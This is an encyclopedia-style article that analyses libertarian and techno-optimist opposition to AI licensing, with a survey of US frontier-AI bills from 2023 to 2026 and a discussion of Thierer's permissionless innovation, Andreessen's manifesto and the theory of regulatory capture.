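# Libertarian and techno-optimist opposition to AI licensing and frontier-model regulation

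## What AI licensing would require and who opposes it

AI licensing would require a company to get a government's permission before building or releasing an advanced AI model. The government could refuse permission, attach conditions to it or withdraw it later. Most proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Supporters compare licensing to the approval a new medicine needs from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), or the certificate a new airliner needs before it can carry passengers.

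The United States has no licensing law for AI models. Proposals for one have drawn steady opposition since 2023 from free-market think tanks, technology investors and techno-optimists, who hold that technological growth is the main source of human welfare and that slowing it does serious harm. Many of these opponents also reject milder measures, including rules for models trained with more than a certain amount of compute and laws that make developers liable for what others do with their models. People on both sides use "licensing" loosely for almost any strict rule, so it is hard to tell what a given opponent is against.

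### Licensing and its alternatives

Suppose a company named Larkfield finishes training a model in March and plans to sell access from April 1. In Larkfield's own tests, the model writes excellent software. It also gives a biology student somewhat more help with dangerous pathogens than a search engine would, and nobody at Larkfield is sure how much more.

Under a licensing law, Larkfield applies for a license and waits for a decision. If the agency is short of staff or cannot decide what the biology result means, the model stays on the company's servers past April 1. The company has to show that the model is safe enough, so uncertainty counts against release. A license can cover the developer, much as a charter covers a bank, or each model before release. Licensing each model is called pre-release approval, vetting, or an "FDA for AI".

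A transparency mandate would let Larkfield keep its April 1 release date. The company would have to publish a safety plan and, on April 1, a report on the model's abilities and the risks it found. Officials could not stop the release on the ground that the report alarmed them. Larkfield would break the law if it published nothing or published something false, and under some versions of the mandate, if it ignored its own plan.

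In a third-party audit, an outside firm examines Larkfield's records and judges whether the company follows its plan, and perhaps whether the plan is any good. A bad finding may embarrass the company or lead to an investigation, but it delays the release only if the law requires a delay. Some bills would have the government license the auditors, known in the bills as independent verification organizations (IVOs), so the word "licensing" appears in bills that don't require a license for any model.

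Liability applies after harm occurs. Larkfield releases the model without filing anything, and in June an extortion gang uses it to shut down a hospital network. The hospital network sues, and the court has facts that nobody had in March. Under a negligence rule, the network must prove that Larkfield was careless, while under strict liability it need only prove that the model caused the harm. The prospect of a lawsuit may still have led Larkfield to delay the release for more testing, but the company would have made that decision itself.

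A ban is simpler than any of these. If the model falls in the forbidden class, Larkfield commits an offense by building it, regardless of any test results.

Several 2026 bills also contain an emergency power that is easy to confuse with licensing. Larkfield may release its model by default, but an official who finds an imminent danger can order the company to stop. Such an order may affect the company in the same way as a refused license, but the government bears the burden of proof, and the model stays on the market unless an official acts.

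Governments can also impose something like licensing without passing a law. A White House executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for developers to share certain models with the government before public release, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Critics call such a review de facto licensing when a company cannot safely decline it because the government could punish the company by other means.

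### From a licensing agency to disclosure laws

The best-known call for licensing came from inside the industry. On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licenses. He also proposed safety standards and independent audits. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page framework that began with a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body. It also included legal liability for AI companies. Both proposals called for licensing in the strict sense, and Congress enacted neither.

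Blumenthal and Hawley returned in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would force developers above a compute threshold to submit their models for government testing before release. The Department of Energy would run the tests. Compulsory testing is not the same as pre-release approval, since a developer might complete the tests, do badly and release anyway. But a bill that makes testing a condition of sale already requires developers to go through the government before they can reach customers, and requiring approval as well would be a small further step. The legislative database AGORA, in its entry *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), lists the bill as proposed and not enacted.

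By May 2025 Altman had changed his position, telling senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. OpenAI has since hosted a blueprint for a federal framework that uses other instruments. According to comments by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, the blueprint's main requirements are severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and a "procurement gate", a condition on government purchases. The institute objected that these requirements rely on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. A licensing agency would face at least as much difficulty, since it would have to approve or refuse models using the same methods.

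The states acted first, by requiring disclosure. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but none requires a state official's consent before release. The details differ, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. Penalties reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in the other two states. Only Illinois requires independent audits, although it sets up no system for licensing the auditors. California and New York enacted their laws in 2025. The Illinois bill was still waiting for the governor's signature in June 2026, and by October *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim,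 2026) listed it among the state laws that a federal act would displace.

### The federal proposals of 2026

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It adopted most of the state requirements and added licensed auditors (IVOs). According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, would license the IVOs and could revoke their licenses. Large developers would have to hire an IVO to check whether they were complying and whether their safety plans were adequate. A developer could publish its model report on the day of release, so the draft required no waiting period or application.

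In exchange, developers would have received three years of preemption, meaning federal law would have overridden state laws specifically aimed at the development of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use the models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Industry, civil society and labor groups also opposed the plan, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

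On July 23 the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced a narrower successor, the FRONTIER Act. Its duties rise with a developer's size and spending. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and pass an annual compliance audit. The very largest must also retain a licensed IVO, which assesses whether their precautions are adequate. Under the bill's broad test of adequacy, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines by harms such as 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The IVO has no veto over a release, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the bill. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. A reader who distrusts regulators could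 still see the beginnings of a licensing standard in the test, because a government-approved body would be weighing a product's benefits against its dangers.

The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, with renewal only on a new finding. The developer could demand an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. The penalty for violating an order would be up to $10 million a day. These limits address several standard objections to licensing, since delay would favor the developer and the power would rest with one official who must give written reasons. They do not address the objection that an official could still stop a lawful product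 on the basis of a prediction.

The sponsors presented the bill in terms familiar to its likely critics. In his office's announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Obernolte promised not to undermine American innovation, and Representative Scott Franklin stressed that startups would avoid "unnecessary federal red tape". Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that one cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing in late August for a September committee session to amend and vote on the bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page listed no action after the bill was referred to committee on the day it was introduced, and the bill was still before Congress in late October.

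By that time Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on October 16. The draft would require outside evaluators, but they would only have to register with the Commerce Department and could certify themselves. It would also make a model much harder to stop. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the department would have to petition a federal court and show a foreseeable and imminent risk from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. In Larkfield's case, if the model looked imminently dangerous on March 30, the Secretary could order a halt under the FRONTIER Act and defend the order afterwards, whereas under Anthropic's draft the department would first have to persuade a judge, who would not have to defer to its opinion.

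Safety advocates attacked the draft. Hashim, who edits the AI policy newsletter Transformer, conceded that it improved on the FRONTIER Act on company security and AI that automates AI research, but argued that it could leave the government with less power to block a dangerous model than it has now. He attributed this to Anthropic's conflict with the executive branch, which in 2026 included the suspension of its Fable model. If he is right, a company that built its reputation on asking for regulation came to share one of the libertarians' main fears, that officials would use power over AI models against companies they disliked. Anthropic said that the draft's wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

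Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later published principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). One is a waiting period before a developer may use a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put the proposed legal wait at 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic adopted voluntarily. Such a wait restricts how a developer uses a model internally and need not involve a permit.

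Two more federal proposals show the range of opinion in Congress. On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports and give the government emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it would leave states free to adopt stronger protections (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors were still seeking advice on the text. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all fields. States have also kept making proposals, including another round in California in November, and each new one makes preemption more valuable to the companies that would have to comply.

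| Proposal | Main instrument | Government permission needed before release? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony, May 2023 | Licensing agency | Yes, above a capability level | Never became law; Altman later opposed pre-release approval |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | Licensing by an oversight body, plus liability | Yes | Never became law |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Compulsory government testing | Testing required; approval is a further step | Proposed, not enacted |
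| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Transparency mandate; audits in Illinois | No | State laws |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Transparency mandate and licensed auditors | No | Discussion draft; the FRONTIER Act grew out of it |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Transparency mandate, licensed auditors, emergency orders | No | Introduced and referred to committee |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Registered evaluators, court orders | No | Leaked draft, under revision |
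| SAFE AI Act, November 2026 | Transparency mandate, outside checks, emergency orders | None announced | Outline only |
| Sanders–Casar proposal, 2026 | Ban on superintelligence | Permission would not be available | Proposed |

Only the two 2023 proposals are licensing in the strict sense. Someone who opposes only licensing could accept most of what Congress was considering at the end of 2026.

### The opponents

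Few of the organized opponents take that narrow position. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, is skeptical of government power in every field it studies. Its technology scholars reject licensing and most other rules written specifically for AI development. They prefer to apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination or product safety when somebody uses AI to do harm. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which has studied the costs of federal regulation since the 1980s, holds a similar view and treats AI as the latest case.

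The R Street Institute, another free-market think tank in Washington, focuses more on what should replace regulation. Its best-known writer on AI, Adam Thierer, opposes a licensing agency and supports federal preemption of state AI laws. He accepts a considerable role for soft law, meaning voluntary standards, industry codes and technical guidance from government bodies that cannot forbid anything. This position is compatible with government testing of models, as long as companies can decline.

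The American Enterprise Institute, an older center-right think tank, takes no institutional positions, but its scholars who write on technology, including James Pethokoukis and Will Rinehart, tend to stress economic growth and the poor record of early regulation. They are less committed than Cato to a general theory of limited government. The Abundance Institute, a nonprofit founded in Utah in 2024 to promote emerging technologies, has campaigned against both licensing and state rules on model development. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, has led its AI work.

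Unlike all of these, Andreessen Horowitz has a direct financial interest in light regulation. The venture capital firm, which Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded in 2009, invests in AI companies and says it speaks for "Little Tech", its name for startups. It fought California's SB 1047, a broader safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and it argues that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave development alone. But in its December 2025 roadmap for federal legislation, the firm accepted a national standard requiring developers to disclose basic facts about their models, and on this point it is more accommodating than some of the think tanks.

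Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that took shape in 2022 and has no office or legislative program. Its most prominent founder is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who first wrote under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. Its followers regard faster technological progress as good in itself and object to nearly any restriction on AI. They have contributed more slogans and enthusiasm than detailed analysis of bills, although some of their ideas also appear in Andreessen's essays.

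Those who object to pre-release approval but accept most other frontier regulation are therefore mainly AI companies and sponsors of the bipartisan bills. They include OpenAI since 2025, Anthropic in its draft, and Obernolte. The think tanks oppose more of frontier regulation, so they have to defend a broader claim.

### General and AI-specific reasons

Opponents of the same bill may have quite different reasons for opposing it. Some of their reasons would apply to any licensing agency. The objections that regulators are slow, come to serve the companies they oversee, and face no consequences for keeping useful products off the market apply to the FDA too, so a critic who accepts drug approval needs to explain why AI is different. Other reasons depend on facts about AI. A critic may hold that nobody can measure a model's dangers before release, or that a general-purpose model is more like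 a book or a computer than a drug. Better tests, or a serious accident that a test would have caught, should weaken these AI-specific arguments but would do little to persuade someone who objects to the state itself.

An investor may sincerely believe an argument against licensing that also protects his portfolio, and his interest doesn't make the argument weaker. But it may explain why he presses one argument and neglects another, and why he accepts a disclosure rule that costs his companies little. Objections to licensing can rest, to differing degrees, on a general distrust of government, on testable claims about AI, and on the business interests of the people who make them.

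## Permissionless innovation and techno-optimism

Opponents of licensing draw on two ideas that are easy to confuse. Permissionless innovation is a rule about the burden of proof: the law should allow a new technology by default and restrict it only after somebody shows that it does serious harm. Techno-optimism is the belief that technological growth is valuable. Supporters of the rule want governments not to interfere, while people who care most about growth may also want governments to fund new technology.

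### Thierer and the burden of proof

Adam Thierer, now at R Street, worked out the rule of permissionless innovation at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University. Thierer (2016), in *Permissionless Innovation*, starts from the "permission question" of whether inventors must get officials' approval before they develop and release something new. People who answer yes follow the precautionary principle, which he defines as the belief that the law should hold back an innovation until its developers can prove that it will cause no harm. Thierer answers no, and argues that anyone who wants a restriction in advance should have to show, with an analysis of benefits and costs, why experiments must stop. In a later book, excerpted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), he wrote that the law should generally consider innovators "innocent until proven guilty".

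The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous. Larkfield cannot prove that its model's help to a biology student is harmless, so a precautionary rule would delay the model's release. Under Thierer's rule, Larkfield can start selling the model on April 1 unless officials show that it is dangerous. That is hard for officials to do because the model and the test results are on Larkfield's servers. Unless another law gives officials access to this evidence, developers will prevail in many such cases under Thierer's rule without officials reviewing the evidence.

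Thierer's main reason for the rule comes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who warned against "trial without error". If people had to know how something would turn out before trying it, they could never try anything, and they would go on suffering from existing hazards that a new invention might have reduced. Thierer adds the idea of opportunity cost, the value of what people give up when they choose one course over another. When a product never reaches the market, the people it would have helped are hard to see, so officials and voters tend to overlook the loss.

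The comparison with criminal law helps his argument less. Courts presume innocence because most people think it is worse to punish an innocent person than to let a guilty one go. The same presumption suits technology only if blocking a good product is usually worse than releasing a bad one. That is plausible for a photo-sharing app, but much less so for a product that could kill thousands of people at once.

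Thierer writes that precaution might make sense where a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and he gives the restrictions on uranium and bazookas as examples. But the examples don't meet his conditions. Most people who wanted to buy uranium would not build a bomb, so harm from any one sale is improbable. Governments restrict it anyway because a bomb would do so much harm. If a small chance of an enormous harm is reason enough to control uranium, it could be reason enough to control a model that helps with pathogens. The dispute is then about how likely and how large the harm is, and a general presumption in favor of innovation can't settle that.

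Thierer also makes the precautionary principle an easy target by defining it as a demand for proof of harmlessness. Gilad Rosner of the IoT Privacy Forum and Vian Bakir of Bangor University, in *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, describe a milder principle: governments should consider possible future harms and act before they are fully certain. They complain that some policymakers present any such precaution as hostility to technology to advance a libertarian agenda. Hardly any licensing regime requires proof that a product will cause no harm. The FDA, for example, approves drugs with serious side effects if the benefits are large enough. Thierer's arguments against demanding such proof are strong, but a supporter of AI licensing can accept them and still want an agency to weigh benefits against risks before release.

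### Andreessen and the cost of delay

Marc Andreessen argued for similar policies on different grounds in two 2023 essays. In June he published *Why AI Will Save the World* (a16z, 2023) on the website of Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z. He reasons that human intelligence improves almost everything people care about, including health, income and science, and that AI will greatly extend it. He concludes that developing AI is a moral obligation. He dismisses four common fears about AI, that it will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful output, end paid work or worsen inequality. He accepts a fifth, that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things, and proposes to deal with it through existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI. He ends by warning of another danger, that China might lead the world in AI.

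The second essay, Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), is broader. He names three sources of economic growth: population, natural resources and technology. Populations are shrinking in rich countries and resource use has limits, so he concludes that only technology can keep growth going. He treats growth as the source of everything else worth having. His list of enemies includes the Precautionary Principle, statism, central planning and regulatory capture. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) pointed out that Andreessen was due at an AI forum hosted by Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer eight days after he posted the manifesto.

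The manifesto's best-known claim is that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that these deaths are "a form of murder" if an AI could have prevented them but others kept it from existing. The reasoning behind the first part is sound but incomplete. If, for illustration, Larkfield's model would speed up medical research enough to save 1,000 lives a month, a three-month review would result in 3,000 deaths. Nobody could identify the people who died because of the delay, and a regulator who looked only at accidents would never count them.

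A full count would include the deaths that a review prevents. Suppose the three months of testing also lower the chance of an accident that would kill five million people. If the chance falls by one in a thousand, the review saves 5,000 lives on average, which is more than the delay loses. If it falls by one in ten thousand, the review saves 500, which is fewer than the delay loses. In general, a delay saves lives on balance when *p* × *H* is greater than *L* × *t*, where *p* is the reduction in the probability of the accident, *H* the number of people it would kill, *L* the lives the model would save each month and *t* the delay in months. Nobody knows these numbers for a real frontier model. Andreessen can leave out *p* × *H* only because he has already decided that AI poses no danger on that scale.

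Fortune (2023) made the same complaint more briefly, asking about the lives that AI could just as theoretically end. It also asked whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow AI in science and medicine. That second question has less force because researchers also use general-purpose models, so a rule that delays all frontier models delays some medical work.

Andreessen doesn't consistently apply his principle that delaying lifesaving technology is a form of murder. In a conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen, published as a16z's *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024), he noted, without objecting, that a drug designed by AI needs FDA approval like any other. Drug approval also delays lifesaving products. If that delay is acceptable because testing prevents enough harm, then not every delay is a form of murder, and the case against testing AI models has to depend on how much harm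 the tests would prevent.

Effective accelerationism is the most radical variant of techno-optimism. Verdon and the other founders describe life, markets and intelligence as results of matter's physical tendency to organize itself to capture more energy, and they want people to help this process along. Some followers don't mind whether humans or machines continue it. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* endorses "accelerationism", which it defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", and puts Verdon's pseudonym at the top of a list of "patron saints". An encyclopedia entry on the essay reports that people regard it as a manifesto for the movement. An important difference is that Andreessen insists that the machines work for people. An argument about lives saved is unlikely to persuade someone who values the process regardless of who benefits.

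### The argument they share

Thierer and Andreessen both rely on an argument with three premises:

1. Leaving people free to experiment has produced large gains.
2. AI resembles earlier technologies in the respects that matter.
3. People can correct AI's harms after they appear.

If all three premises are true, licensing prevents large gains and adds little safety. The premise about correction depends on two questions that are disputed separately: what anyone can learn about a model before release, and how fast harm spreads afterwards. The premises about past gains and AI's resemblance to earlier technology rest largely on historical evidence.

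### Gains with and without permission

The standard example of free experimentation is the internet of the 1990s. Until the early 1990s, its users could not do business on it. Thierer quotes a 1982 MIT handbook that warned students it was illegal to use ARPAnet, the government network from which the internet grew, for anything that did not directly support government business. The Clinton administration later opened the network to commerce. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 did not extend the old rules for telephone and broadcasting companies to the internet, and its Section 230 shielded websites from most liability for what their users posted. The administration's 1997 framework for electronic commerce said that "the private sector should lead", and in 1998 Congress blocked discriminatory taxes on the internet. Founders went on to launch online shops, search engines, blogs and social networks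 without needing an agency's approval.

Libertarians like this example because it seems to show the same technology before and after the government lifted a ban. Politicians of both parties supported the change. The example also illustrates how little officials can foresee. Juan Londono, a technology analyst at Cato, used it against AI licensing in the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026). He wrote that no regulator thirty years ago expected the internet to produce such large markets or so many small online businesses. He was answering people who blame light regulation for misinformation and political polarization on social media. But if officials could not foresee the benefits, they could not foresee those harms either, so unpredictability alone doesn't tell us whether regulating too much or too little would be worse.

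The before-and-after comparison is also weaker than it looks. Thierer lists email among the innovations that spread after commerce arrived, but the 1982 handbook already included a warning to students about what they sent by email. Cheap personal computers and the World Wide Web arrived in the same years as the new policy, and each would have increased traffic by itself. Governments also paid for much of the groundwork. The US government funded ARPAnet, the web was invented at a government-funded European physics laboratory, and Andreessen helped create the Mosaic browser in 1993 at a federally funded computing center in Illinois. Section 230 was a legal privilege that most industries don't have. The history therefore supports public research followed by private freedom and generous legal protection. It is still strong evidence against licensing websites, since no official could have picked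 the useful ones in advance.

Critics' larger objection is that the example is selective. Aviation and medicine also changed the world, and they did much of it under systems of approval. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the US government responsible for certifying aircraft and licensing pilots. Aviation companies had lobbied for the law, partly because frequent crashes frightened off customers and investors. Air travel grew enormously in the following decades and became far safer. In 1938, after a poisonous elixir had killed more than a hundred people, Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, although they could go ahead if the FDA raised no objection in time. Since 1962 they have needed the agency's explicit approval and have had to prove that the drug works. Antibiotics became common medicines under the earlier system, and statins and effective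 treatments for HIV reached patients under the later one.

Thierer would reply that medicine shows the harm done by requiring permission. He quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who called health "a painful business to be in" because of regulation, and an investor who said he runs away from any business plan that needs FDA approval. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had sharply cut the number of new drugs without making the remaining ones more effective. This is good evidence that requiring approval has drawbacks. But the investors' remarks don't show how many dangerous products the FDA kept off the market, and Thierer's book doesn't give a count.

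Experimenting without permission worked very well for the internet, where most mistakes did little harm and were easy to reverse. Aviation and medicine, where mistakes kill people, made great progress while requiring approval, though perhaps they would have made more without it. This history refutes the idea that an industry cannot flourish if it has to ask permission, but it doesn't prove that either system was best for its field, because nobody can test the alternative. Aviation regulators also had an advantage that AI regulators may lack, since engineers already understood a good deal about why aircraft crashed.

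### How far AI resembles earlier technology

Opponents of licensing often compare fears about AI to past fears about new technologies. Andreessen says that electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet all set off moral panics. Thierer has collected explanations for this pattern, including nostalgia, people's dislike of losing what they have, and the fact that bad news sells. He applied the pattern to AI in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), writing that every major technological revolution leads to demands for political control and that "the argument is always the same".

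Past false alarms are a reason to examine the next warning closely, but they can't show that it is false, as Andreessen concedes when he says that a moral panic may contain a legitimate concern. Explaining why people are frightened doesn't establish whether they are right, either. Andreessen's record of false alarms is also biased, because he relies on the Pessimists Archive, which collects old warnings that now look silly. An archive of warnings that came true would include leaded gasoline and asbestos, which companies sold for decades after doctors had raised the alarm.

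Andreessen also argues that AI is a computer program, "owned by people and controlled by people", and has no more wish to kill anyone than a toaster does. But a program can do damage without wanting to. The danger depends on whether it can carry out long tasks with little supervision, and whether its owners can predict and stop what it does. By 2026 AI models were finding and exploiting software flaws on their own. Londono granted that such models could enable even an amateur to launch a large cyberattack. He concluded that the government should stick to voluntary testing through CAISI, which he described as an early alert system.

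The argument that AI resembles earlier technologies is stronger in cybersecurity. Ed Tarnowski, in the R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* (2026), argues that AI helps attackers find flaws faster and defenders find and repair them faster. Delaying a release therefore leaves banks, hospitals and utilities exposed for longer if they have to wait for the best tools. That is also a reason to give defenders early access, which a government or a company could do while withholding the model from everyone else.

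Andreessen Horowitz's nine-part plan from December 2025, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, says that AI will allow people with minimal technical skills to carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. A few sentences later it says that AI "does not create net-new incremental risk", because defenders gain as well. This doesn't follow, because the public may still be worse off if many more people can attack and a small hospital is slow to install security updates. The imbalance could be larger in biology, where a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute even when scientists have identified the pathogen.

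AI resembles earlier technology in some uses but not in others. A model that drafts contracts is much like a word processor, but one that can break into computer networks or help design a pathogen is closer to the exceptions Thierer would make to permissionless innovation. A frontier model may be able to do all of these. Opponents of licensing can still argue that the dangerous abilities are small or that a license would not contain them, but they need to support this with evidence about particular models rather than the history of radio.

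### Public money and the limits of the state

Libertarians and techno-optimists usually oppose the same bills, and Andreessen's manifesto draws heavily on libertarian ideas. It cites Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners cannot know what scattered buyers and sellers know. But Andreessen calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy", and he judges governments mainly by whether they speed technology up or slow it down.

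Libertarians have two objections to government power that would remain even if government worked quickly. The first is about rights. Thierer says that permissionless innovation "is about freedom", and he argues that a free society should not turn every sensible ethical rule into a law. The second is about incentives. Established companies and interest groups lobby to protect what they already have, while companies that a rule would prevent from existing cannot lobby against it. This argument also applies to subsidies, because officials who control a budget face the same pressure as officials who control a permit.

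Techno-optimists are much more relaxed about subsidies than libertarians are. Andreessen praises Richard Nixon's 1973 call for 1,000 nuclear power plants by 2000, which was not a libertarian project. When he brought up the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes American semiconductor factories, in his 2024 conversation with Cowen, he didn't object to the subsidy. He complained that it had not yet produced any factories and that regulation might be the reason. His manifesto also contains a good argument for public spending, though he doesn't use it that way. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that inventors capture only about 2 percent of the value their technology creates. If that is right, private companies will do less research than would be good for everyone, because most of the benefit goes to others. Economists have long used this reasoning to defend government funding of science.

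Four of the nine parts of the Andreessen Horowitz roadmap ask for public investment or government adoption of AI:

- **Skills.** The government would support retraining, apprenticeships and certificates, and schools would teach children about AI from an early age.
- **Infrastructure.** A new National AI Competitiveness Institute could give startups, researchers and agencies access to compute, data and testing tools. Public data would go into an "Open Data Commons", and energy policy would keep startups from paying for the power needs of the largest companies.
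- **Research.** Federal money would support basic research, including risky projects that might fail.
- **Government services.** Every federal agency would write a plan with deadlines for using AI, run pilot projects and make sure that small companies could compete for its contracts.

The other five parts deal with harmful uses, children, national security, transparency, and the division of power between the federal government and the states. The firm invests in many of the startups that would receive this help. But the plan also fits the philosophy of the firm's founder, since someone who believes technology is the main source of human welfare has little reason to refuse public money that produces more of it.

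A strict libertarian would object to much of this list, since someone at the new institute would have to decide who gets the computers, and applicants would lobby. R Street's writers don't reject every role for government. In congressional testimony in September 2025, summarized by the R Street Institute, Thierer proposed a standing working group under the National Institute of Standards and Technology and CAISI to resolve conflicts between federal and state AI policy. That would coordinate government without making it a major investor. The R Street Institute's *Licensing the future* (October 2026) criticized a bill by Senator Mark Kelly that would expand job retraining, which Andreessen Horowitz supports, and unemployment benefits, which the roadmap doesn't mention.

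The difference also matters for licensing, because techno-optimists could in principle change their minds about it. Andreessen calls the failure to build more nuclear plants perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime, and he blames the Precautionary Principle. But the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 also turned many people against nuclear power. If an early AI disaster would turn people against AI in a similar way, a techno-optimist who cares about the long run might accept a quick licensing process that made such a disaster less likely, but a libertarian who objects to asking permission would still refuse.

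## Licensing as protection for established companies

Someone who would accept a quick licensing process still has to ask whom it would serve. Many opponents answer that it would serve the companies that already lead the AI industry. They are describing regulatory capture, the process by which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Applied to AI, the argument has four steps:

1. Established companies help write the rules, because they have the expertise and the lobbyists.
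2. Much of the cost of complying is fixed, so a small company pays about as much as a large one.
3. The same cost takes a far larger share of a small company's revenue.
4. Fewer new companies enter the market, and the established ones end up with more of it.

The argument makes one claim about who writes the rules and another about how the rules affect competition, and either could be true without the other. Officials with no ties to industry might accidentally write a rule that ruins startups, while lobbyists might write one that favors their clients without harming startups.

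### Stigler, Friedman and Yandle

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that established companies with political power gain more from rules that keep newcomers out than from cash subsidies, because newcomers would enter the industry to share the cash. He proposed that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry, and that regulation of an industry is as a rule "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938, and that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had used its powers to cut the rate of new bank openings by 60 percent. The number of licensed interstate trucking companies had fallen for decades, even though the freight they carried grew and more than 5,000 applications for new certificates arrived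 each year.

Stigler also tested his theory on a case where an old industry faced a new technology. In the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking short-distance freight from the railroads. If the railroads had influenced these limits, the limits should have been strictest where rail journeys were short and trucks competed directly. Stigler found that pattern, but the limits were also looser where many farmers owned trucks and where the roads could bear the weight. Together the three factors explained about half of the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks. The railroads therefore influenced the limits, but so did farmers and public concern about damage to roads.

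In *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, Carrigan and Coglianese point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, though people now identify the article with the idea. A retrospective in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness. Its main example is Stigler's claim that, as a rule, regulation is designed and operated primarily for the industry's benefit.

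Milton Friedman (1962) made a similar argument about occupational licenses in *Capitalism and Freedom*. He observed that cheated customers rarely ask for a license and that the pressure "invariably comes from members of the occupation itself", although legislators justify licenses as protection for the public. He quoted the legal scholar Walter Gellhorn's finding that 75 percent of American licensing boards consisted entirely of people who held the license. Friedman reasoned that barbers care a great deal about the rules for barbers, while their customers spend too little on haircuts to travel to the legislature and complain. He proposed a general presumption against this kind of government activity because he thought nobody would organize to fight each license separately.

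Friedman also distinguished licensing from two milder controls. Under registration, anyone who puts their name on a list may do the work. Under certification, the government vouches for people who pass a test, but others may still compete with them. For AI, CAISI could certify the models it had tested and leave companies free to sell the rest. New companies could then sell models without government approval, although Friedman warned that certification often turns into licensing later. Certification would also protect only people who choose between products. If criminals use an uncertified model to attack a hospital, the patients had no say in the choice of model, so the case for certifying accountants doesn't fully answer the case for licensing dangerous technology.

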